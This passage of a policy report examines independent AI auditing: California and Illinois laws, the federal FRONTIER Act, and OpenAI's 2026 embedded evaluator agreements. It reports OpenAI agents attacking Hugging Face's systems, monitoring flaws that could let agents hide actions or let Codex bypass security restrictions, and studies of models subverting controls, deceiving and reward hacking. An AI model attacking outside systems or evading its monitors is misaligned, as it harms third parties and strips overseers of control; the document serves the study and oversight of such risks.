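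Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom brought their start forward through the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026):

| Task | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the criteria and procedures for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Open the register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban unregistered auditors | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

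The Illinois audit duty begins a month after California's register is now due to open, and the two states cover much the same companies because they use the same thresholds. A developer could hire a California IVO for its Illinois audit and cite the IVO's designation as evidence of competence. Illinois does not require this, so a developer that wanted a more lenient auditor could choose a different one.

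### How SB 813 lost its liability protection

SB 813 originally concerned how long occupational therapists must keep their clients' records, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the bill's versions. In the first AI version, in 2025, the attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organisations" for renewable three-year terms. Each would have submitted a plan for reducing particular risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, then certified models that met its requirements and withdrawn certificates from those that no longer did.

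In return, a developer sued over an injury or damaged property could have raised the certificate as an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even when the person suing has proved the rest of the case. The next version weakened this to a rebuttable presumption. A court would have assumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the person suing proved otherwise. Later versions dropped both the certificates and the presumption.

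The protection met opposition, and the case against it is strong. Developers could have chosen the certifier with the easiest requirements, while people who lost the right to compensation would have had no say in the choice. A certificate that blocks lawsuits is also worth far more than one that only reassures customers, so developers would have had more reason to seek a lenient certifier and more money to offer it. Under a rule like California's first version, the breast implant maker PIP could have used TÜV Rheinland's certificate as a defence against its patients' claims, unless the law made an exception for fraud.

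A good argument for the protection was that developers need a reason to let outsiders examine their models under a voluntary scheme, and relief from lawsuits is one of the few rewards a state can offer without spending money. The enacted law offers much less, so fewer developers are likely to volunteer. A state that wants thorough audits without a liability shield probably has to make them compulsory.

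The accrediting body also changed between versions of the bill. One version would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety to write two sets of standards by mid-2026, one for compliance with California law and a more advanced one for systems that substantially exceeded it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described IVOs in that version as "effectively super-auditors", who could judge whether a system went beyond the legal minimum. The enacted law drops the commission and gives the work to the Government Operations Agency. The state now only has to set criteria for IVOs and consider standards that others have published, rather than write two sets of its own.

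### The November 2026 report

The executive order also gave the agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. The order listed four for it to consider: placing IVOs inside the laboratories of large developers, having IVOs verify the documents developers must already file, creating a "kill switch" for advanced models, and widening the list of incidents companies must report. The order revived parts of a bill that Newsom had vetoed two years earlier, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted. Between the veto and the order, AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

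The agency responded with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which recommends that the state set minimum standards for AI companies and that independent organisations test models throughout training, development and deployment. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), four outside experts advised on it: the technology executive Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, and Rob Reich of Stanford, a former adviser to CAISI's predecessor.

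IVOs would need a licence for this work. They would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess models continually with sufficient access, and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying an Anadolu Agency report. These duties would go well beyond those in Illinois, where the auditor need not test a model and the developer redacts the report before submitting it. The proposal would also make SB 813's voluntary tier a requirement for doing the work.

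The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or technical skill. That power would be useful only if someone detected the lapse, and the register under AB 1405 relies largely on complaints. Routine inspections or backchecks would make the threat of revocation more credible.

The proposals are more cautious about payment. They recommend that the state "consider" having officials assign evaluations to auditors, the change the Gujarat experiment supports. If the legislature declines, each developer would still choose its own licensed examiner. Developers would also still pay their auditors under the proposed surcharge on audit fees, because the surcharge would go to CalCompute.

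One recommendation would let officials order the immediate shutdown of a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the system. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed. The state's emergency office would investigate afterwards. This procedure would be almost as quick as the Commerce Department's secret letter to Anthropic and would leave much more for a court and the public to examine.

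The shutdown power would also let the state act on an evaluator's negative findings. But it is reserved for extreme cases, like the penalties in Gujarat that changed the behavior of only the worst polluters. The state would need lesser penalties for models that fell short of the standards but were not extreme cases.

The recommendations bind nobody until the legislature acts on them. Legislators return to Sacramento on 7 December and can introduce new bills from then, when Newsom will have only weeks left in office. His successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to work quickly with them to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law", according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. His promise does not cover licensed evaluators, and a licensing scheme would be harder to set up than a reporting rule. Anthropic welcomed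 the report's contribution to the debate on independent evaluation but did not endorse the licences or the assignment of auditors.

### Arguments over the state laws

Bauer-Kahan's case for the California laws is that AI companies cannot be left to grade their own homework (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). At a hearing on AB 1405, Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, argued that businesses could not work without audited accounts and that registered auditors could give the public the same confidence in AI, according to Citizen Portal's summary of his testimony. The Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, supported both bills as complementary parts of one framework.

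The public seems to want more than the legislature has passed. In a spring 2026 Carnegie Endowment survey, about three in four Californians said the government should require tests of advanced models, Jefferson Public Radio reported. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluators. The signatories know the field, but some have a financial interest because they would sell the services that the standards govern.

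Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature" at the same hearing. She argued that AI auditing has no objective standards or professional frameworks for judging an auditor's quality, so a register would encourage uneven audits and create distrust. This is the most serious objection to the law, and the final text only partly answers it. Auditors must have a written procedure that refers to published standards, but they can choose which ones to follow, much as auditors of large online platforms do in Europe. Two registered auditors could therefore examine the same developer against different benchmarks, reach opposite conclusions and both comply with the law.

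Her objection is a better argument for writing standards quickly than for leaving auditors unregulated. The ban on unregistered auditors starts 20 months after the agency must publish its criteria for IVOs, which gives the working groups some time. Illinois has less time, because its first audits are due in 2028 even if no one has agreed on what a good audit requires. Its emergency agency can issue guidance and should publish some before then.

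The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, also objects to companies having to satisfy different requirements in each state. So far the differences are modest. Incident reports are due within 72 hours in Illinois and New York and within 15 days in California, though the November report would cut that to 48 hours. Illinois and California count an event as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and New York sets the figure at 100. A company can handle these differences by following the strictest rule on each point.

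If several states licensed evaluators under different criteria, a developer might need a different evaluator in each state to examine the same model, and there are too few good evaluators for that. States could avoid this by accepting each other's licences, but developers could then choose the most lenient evaluator in any state, as device makers can among the EU's notified bodies. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would avoid both problems by creating a single national licence.

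## The FRONTIER Act: licensed private evaluators in a federal bill

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed American plan for giving second-stage review to licensed private organisations. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026. It is based on a much longer discussion draft they published in June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license independent verification organisations (IVOs), and the largest developers would have to hire one. Trahan has since begun to rewrite the bill, but by late November she had released only a summary of her changes, so the July text, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), was still the only complete version.

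### A compute threshold and two tests of size

The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other substantial modification, so a developer could not stay under the threshold by moving work from pre-training to later stages. Two tests of the company's size over the previous 36 months then determine how much outside review it needs. The duties are cumulative, so a very large developer has all of them.

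| Developer | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained a model above 10^26 operations, or begun to | A public report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | A published safety framework; a yearly compliance audit by a third party |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Ongoing assessment by a licensed IVO, with a report at least every six months |

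AI spending means what a company pays to develop, train, modify, secure and evaluate its models. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, presents the bill's test as a way to spare smaller companies "unnecessary federal red tape". The Illinois audit law covers only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, whereas the bill would require an audit of a start-up that had earned just over $50 million in three years and spent $1 billion on AI.

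However, a company must meet both tests, so one that spent $20 billion before it sold anything would need neither an auditor nor an IVO, however capable its model. Models that cost little to train could also avoid outside review. On Heim and Koessler's cost estimate, a company could train a flagged model for less than a tenth of the spending that triggers an audit.

The Under Secretary could raise any of these figures but not lower them, and would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency when reviewing them. But such advances let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold. The bill also has no equivalent of the European Commission's power to designate a dangerous model below the threshold.

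### A compliance audit and a judgement of adequacy

The yearly audit closely resembles the one in Illinois. Both ban fees that depend on the result, and neither requires the auditor to have a licence. The auditor can see unredacted records and question staff, but the developer can require it to read sensitive documents on the premises and can restrict note-taking.

An IVO has the much harder job of judging whether a very large developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. It uses the same casualty and damage figures for a catastrophe as California law. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or is no longer under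 human control. The assessment also includes a developer's internal use of its models, which the EU's AI Act may not cover.

Weighing benefits against risks is partly a political judgement. Suppose a model could speed up drug research but also help a terrorist. An IVO would have to estimate the value of the new drugs and the chance of an attack, then decide whether the drugs justified the risk. The bill provides no method for this, so two competent IVOs could read the same evidence and disagree.

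The reporting rules are stronger than those in Illinois, where the developer redacts the report before officials receive it. An IVO must send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first. The report must describe any material limits on the IVO's access. If new information shows that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, the IVO must report that within seven days. This requirement partly addresses Brundage and colleagues' concern that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

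### How an organisation gets and loses a licence

The Under Secretary would have 180 days from the bill's enactment to write the licensing rules. An organisation would then apply with a plan that sets out:

- the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use
- how it would prescribe corrective action and check that the developer had taken it
- how it would keep its methods up to date as models change
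- the technical qualifications of its staff and any subcontractors

Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate to "ensure" that the models it assesses reach acceptable levels of protection. Panels of experts on particular dangers can advise on granting and revoking licences. An IVO can subcontract specialised work, such as tests of biological knowledge, but remains responsible for the result. Small specialist evaluators could therefore take part without holding a licence.

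Nobody could meet these conditions if the Under Secretary read them literally. No plan can ensure that a model is safe, and an IVO funded by fees from AI companies is hardly independent of their industry. The Under Secretary would have to relax both conditions, so the rigor of licensing would depend heavily on who held the office.

The bill lists six findings that require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence. Most concern the IVO's conduct and methods, such as a misleading plan, a failure to follow the plan, a loss of independence or methods that new technology has made obsolete. The most unusual finding is that models the IVO verified failed to achieve acceptable levels of protection. In that case, the IVO can keep its licence only by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the failure arose because the developer did not apply it.

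Revocation gives an IVO a reason to be strict, because an IVO that pleases one client with a lenient report could lose its licence, and with it all its clients. PCAOB inspectors mainly check whether an accounting firm gathered enough evidence, whereas an IVO would also be accountable for whether its conclusion was right. The exception encourages candour, since an IVO cannot lose its licence over a weakness that it reported with an adequate remedy. It may also encourage IVOs to list every imaginable weakness, but a vague warning without an adequate remedy would not protect them.

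The threat of losing its licence works on an IVO only if someone discovers its failure. Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient IVO might operate for years without one. The Under Secretary could act before a disaster, but would have to check the IVO's conclusions to find a bad one. The threat is also weaker because few companies have earned $5 billion and spent $10 billion on AI in three years. An IVO might therefore have only one or two clients, and losing one would hurt almost as much as losing the licence.

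Revocation would also be hard to use if there were only two or three IVOs, because developers would lose their reviewer. Germany's audit regulator faced a similar problem with EY after Wirecard collapsed. The bill sets no fines for IVOs, so unless the regulations add milder penalties, the Under Secretary might often have to choose between revoking a licence and doing very little.

### When the duty begins

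A very large developer would have to hire an IVO within a year of the Under Secretary first licensing one "with capacity to accept an engagement". A company that reached the required size later would have at least 90 days. This rule is probably meant to avoid a queue like the one for medical device certificates in Europe.

The rule has no final date, however, so an Under Secretary could suspend the duty indefinitely by licensing nobody. A hostile administration could do this without asking Congress to change the law. Conversely, a single IVO with room for one client would start the countdown for every very large developer. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would report each year on the number of IVOs, their capacity to meet demand and their independence, so Congress would at least learn of a shortage.

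### Payment, corrective action and liability

Developers would choose their own IVOs and presumably pay them, because the bill requires a developer to "retain" one and provides no other funding. The bill bans fees that depend on the result only for the less demanding yearly audit. Section 5, which governs IVOs, has no rule on payment. The Under Secretary's regulations must address conflicts of interest and require IVOs to report their funding, so they could add such a ban. But the Gujarat reform also stopped factories from choosing their auditors, while the bill lets developers choose theirs.

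When an IVO recommends corrective action, the developer has 14 days to describe in writing what it has done or intends to do. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the original assessment, the developer must send the Under Secretary a report that includes this opinion. A developer that fails to hire an IVO, give it access or file these reports risks a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

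The bill does not expressly penalise a developer that rejects the IVO's advice. The regulations must define when corrective action becomes mandatory, which may close this gap. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, has said of outside testers in general that they "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

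The strongest of those tools in the bill is an emergency order. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days under a provisional order and for renewable 90-day periods under a final one. The secretary must publish final orders with their reasons, subject to redactions, and send Congress a copy of every order within three days. Such an order would be the only way for the government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It could not use a secret letter like the one sent to Anthropic in June on those grounds, though it might still claim a different reason.

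Licensed IVOs would be almost immune from lawsuits. If a model that an IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious physical injury, not for property loss alone, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had met its legal duties and followed official guidance could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of the term from the law that protects makers of vaccines and other products for public health emergencies.

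Some protection makes practical sense because a small IVO could not pay for $1 billion in damage and probably could not buy insurance against it. Without a shield, few organisations would apply for a licence. But the bill's shield also covers negligence, so the main penalty a careless IVO faces is losing its licence. A Paris court found TÜV Rheinland negligent over the PIP breast implants, and a similar claim against an IVO would fail under the bill. Capping liability at some multiple of the IVO's fees would keep part of the deterrent at a cost that insurers could estimate.

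The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, to reproduce an IVO's findings, to check whether a developer had taken corrective action, or after an incident. A private IVO would do this work, and the bill does not require it to be a different IVO from the one that did the original assessment. Government staff could read unredacted reports and supporting papers but would have no right to test a model themselves. The closest the bill comes to in-house testing is a technical assessment, which the secretary must prepare before a final emergency order if the department has published methods for one. The bill also has no provision for giving IVOs the classified intelligence that government testers can use.

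### Regulatory markets

The IVO scheme closely follows an idea that Gillian Hadfield, one of the advisers on California's November report, developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In papers published in 2019 and 2023, they proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Companies must buy regulation from a licensed regulator, and the regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government checks the outcomes and withdraws licences from regulators that fall short. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, while an industry that regulates itself does not answer to the public.

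Supporters of the FRONTIER Act make a similar case. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, welcomes the bill as a step towards a competitive marketplace of verifiers. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, from the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, argues that private specialists have more expertise and capacity than the Commerce Department, and that the department can concentrate on licensing criteria and emergencies.

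The theory works best when the government can measure the outcome. The 2019 paper used the example of attacks that fool the AI in commercial drones. A government could count the drone accidents among each private regulator's customers and compare the totals. It cannot compare regulators this way on AI catastrophes, because it hopes to prevent even the first one. The Under Secretary would therefore have to judge an IVO mainly by its methods, which requires much of the technical knowledge that the market was supposed to supply.

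IVOs would also have less power than Hadfield and Clark's private regulators. They could recommend changes and report dangers, but only the government could compel a developer to act. That limits what a captured IVO could do, but it means a good one would rely on the Under Secretary to act on its findings.

### Objections to the market

A developer choosing among several IVOs could pick the one whose benchmarks its model was most likely to pass. IVOs would then compete on leniency rather than methods, as the record of notified bodies and bond-rating agencies suggests. The bill has some defences against this. The regulations must set minimum requirements for assessments, and the Under Secretary receives every report directly and can order findings reproduced. But comparing IVOs would be hard if each used its own methods on one or two companies.

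This objection assumes that many organisations hold licences. If only one or two did, developers could not shop around, but there would also be little competition to improve methods, and the Under Secretary would find it hard to revoke a licence. The scheme needs enough IVOs that any one can be replaced, but not so many that the weakest can survive by being lenient. If IVOs were assigned to developers, having many would do no harm, so this balance would not be needed.

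Bogen co-wrote a paper in September that warns of capture, in which the companies under review come to control the reviewers or the rules, and of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from newcomers, Broadband Breakfast reported. Moats are less of a worry under this bill, because its high spending thresholds would spare newcomers the costliest duties. Capture of the IVOs is more plausible, because they would depend on a few rich clients and probably hire from them. OpenAI supports the bill, perhaps because it expects a tolerable burden or because it wants credible reviewers. Bogen's paper adds that industry proposals mostly address catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights, which is also true of the FRONTIER Act.

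Jim Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. Developers and IVOs would have to keep assessment reports and supporting papers for at least five years, but the bill does not specify what a developer must record while it trains and tests a model. An IVO that arrives after a release decision may find only the company's later account of that decision.

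The licensing agency's weakness seems the most serious problem, because the answers to the other objections depend on a competent Under Secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the position. The bill authorises no money or special hiring powers, and it allows fees only to cover the cost of registering large developers. The secretary of commerce appoints the Under Secretary, without the presidential nomination and Senate vote that the department's other under secretaries need. The LessWrong post predicts "an unprepared, underpowered office".

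The June draft was better on this point. It would have put CAISI in charge and given it $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). It would also have let the centre pay technical experts above the normal government scale, according to the LessWrong post. Even so, an average of $100 million a year is less than a third of the PCAOB's budget, and the PCAOB's inspectors can rely on detailed standards. Under the FRONTIER Act, an Under Secretary with a tiny staff would have to write standards for a new profession in 180 days, then judge the methods of applicants who know more than the staff do. Congress could still provide money separately, and expert panels could supply some knowledge, but neither would make the office independent of the secretary.

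### Status and rival proposals

LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with a second referral to the science committee. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, sought a September committee vote and, after the Hugging Face attack, new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Obernolte later said he hoped for a November hearing (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and Democrats will then control both chambers.

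Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to her changes by the end of November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. It would also override only state laws that are less strict than the federal rules. The July text would bar states from imposing new transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting duties on developers, which would displace the Illinois audit. California's register might survive because it puts duties on auditors rather than developers.

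Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) confirms that Trahan's summary, released on 19 November, lets state laws that are more protective remain in force. A state could then require a stricter review in addition to the federal one, and developers would lose much of the uniformity that the July text offered.

Other members of Congress would give the government a larger part in the review. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a SAFE AI Act under which NIST would lead a process to test and verify models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Hawley and Blumenthal's proposed Department of Energy programme would also keep testing under federal control. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency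 exists to protect the public. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws and has just won a House seat, is closer to the FRONTIER Act. He favours independently verified safety standards, with fines for companies that violate them.

The White House prefers voluntary measures. In September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that includes internal and external auditors but does not require anyone to hire them. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported in early December that continuous independent evaluation was among the leading proposals in Congress. Lawmakers had not agreed on what to include in a final bill or whether it should override state law.

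## Outside evaluators inside OpenAI in 2026

While Congress debates licences, American AI developers decide whether to admit outside evaluators, and no public body accredits the evaluators they choose. OpenAI admitted several groups in 2026, and its arrangements with them are an example of private review in which the company under review sets the terms.

### Six days on site

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated the attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they at first had only two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

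Three people had six days on site, or at most 18 person-days. They had far more material than they could read, and they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. OpenAI supplied roughly $400,000 of credits, about $22,000 per person-day.

The investigators acknowledged that this shortcut had drawbacks, writing in their report that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote on X in August that the agents' work often left out key details, was wrong or overconfident, or was very hard to understand. He also admitted that researchers lack good ways to work out what a group of AI agents is doing and why. That was the inquiry's central question, so its account of what the agents did is probably more reliable than its account of why they did it.

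The free credits were presumably for OpenAI's own models. If so, the investigators used the company's models to read the records of those models' misconduct, and would have struggled to notice if a model left out evidence against similar models. Nobody has reported such an omission. A financial auditor would not let the client's staff choose which invoices to read, and an AI inquiry could avoid the same problem by repeating part of the analysis with a different developer's models.

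### A test of OpenAI's monitoring

METR and Redwood also tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. Each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August, according to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story published by CNA. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They worked on company devices that never left the premises, and OpenAI staff accompanied them.

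They found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Another might have let Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, get round security restrictions and act with its user's full permissions. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they did not verify the repairs, which would have taken only a short return visit.

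This pilot is the best evidence so far that working inside a company helps, because in three weeks two people found flaws that an ordinary customer could hardly have looked for. The public learned much less than OpenAI, which received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

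Earlier engagements gave developers even more control. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR did get useful access, including a version of the model without guardrails and the model's unedited reasoning.

Anthropic had similar powers over METR's review of part of its August risk report. The company could veto publication or redact any part of the text, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The reviewers expect different terms in future. Even an unused veto can affect a review, because the reviewers know about it while they write. It adds to the soft pressure on evaluators who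 need to be invited back.

### The case for working inside the company

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models, but usually only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late, because incidents like the Hugging Face attack arise much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally for months before releasing it, and the danger then depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

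An evaluator working inside the company can examine training records, internal incidents and earlier versions of a model. Apollo would profit from this conclusion, since it sells its expertise to developers, but the argument is sound because even a perfect test of the finished GPT-5.6 could not have shown how OpenAI was supervising agents in its own test environments.

On 12 September, Anthropic pledged to admit evaluators with employee-level access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Altman's phrase was "employee-like access". METR then set out what it would want. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* introduces three proposed assessments:

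- whether a developer's internal incidents point to worse misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, and whether training may be hiding the evidence
- whether the developer's internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them
- how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research

For the first of these, METR wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones reported that this would include the training code and the company's simulation tools.

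Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a method similar to an ordinary audit, in which the developer makes a specific safety claim, such as that its training did not reward deception, and the evaluator tries to confirm or disprove it. This gives the evaluator a clear task and produces a definite answer for readers. However, a developer could choose only claims it expects the evaluator to confirm.

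### The November agreements

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on 16 November, with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common rules on security, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. The four engagements cover different subjects on quite different terms.

Apollo Research is to investigate whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described a plan to send six people for four months. They would examine whether training encourages subversion, whether strong tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

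Apollo can examine relevant code and data, training results with the model's reasoning and rewards, and intermediate versions of models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Its access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property, but not merely because disclosing it would look bad. Apollo can suggest employees to talk to, but OpenAI must approve them.

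Apollo will publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the rules Apollo agreed to. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its findings. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal, which will at least show readers where to be suspicious. OpenAI supplies the tools and computing.

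By early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, was complaining that OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had already acknowledged that the terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, warned that Apollo might not be able to reach a definite answer. On a narrow reading of the agreement, Apollo could address its question about training for one model but probably not its question about internal use.

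**Transluce**, a non-profit research laboratory, will conduct a second-stage review of OpenAI's internal tests, examining whether they detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a good score without doing the task as intended). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work from early December. The staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will have access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, as well as the models' raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts of past runs.

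OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets anything more. Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers computing, devices and office space. Disputes can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full report.

The public version cannot include results about internal-only models, even though the Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing. If Transluce finds a serious fault in a model that OpenAI never releases, only the company and its board committee will learn of it. Regulators could act on such a finding, but Transluce's published terms do not provide for sharing it with them. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not yet settled its terms.

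**METR** plans two assessments. In the first, it will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can sample saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour in training and tests, and the monitoring records, and it sets its own priorities within that run. In the second, METR would again try to defeat OpenAI's monitoring, but the two have only a preliminary agreement on this assessment. METR has traditionally taken no fees from the developers it evaluates.

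METR's first assessment is the most promising of the four because METR can choose what to look for. But OpenAI chose the run, and it acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that the work is "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. OpenAI might fairly reply that this run, its largest, is the obvious place to start.

**Goodfire** specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Its researchers will use its software to monitor training runs, find the causes of bad behaviour and improve alignment. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.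 The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but helping to fix a model is different from reviewing it, and auditors of American companies may not check their own work.

### OpenAI's promise and its reply

Critics compared these terms with Altman's September promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that talking to staff helps evaluators find their blind spots (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce itself described its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

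OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's outside assurance work, wrote on X that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, considers the assessments far from independent because OpenAI decides so much of what they cover.

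Escorts, company laptops and cooling-off periods have a reasonable purpose. AI companies fear that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals, Reuters reported, and an organisation like METR works for several of them. But that fear doesn't explain why an evaluator that has already signed a confidentiality agreement should need approval for each colleague it talks to.

The rule on conversations especially restricts employees who want to report a problem. If someone who isn't on the list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they can discuss anything of substance. OpenAI had also dismissed three employees who worked on safety, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, colleagues could reasonably hesitate to approach an evaluator if the company will hear about it. Korbak,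 who knows how the earlier inquiry worked but also has a grievance, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly.

### The evaluators' own conditions

Evaluators had written down what they wanted before OpenAI signed anything. On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum, a body that develops standards for independent AI testing, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, Brundage, and the chief executive of Transluce. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions, which OpenAI's terms meet to very different degrees:

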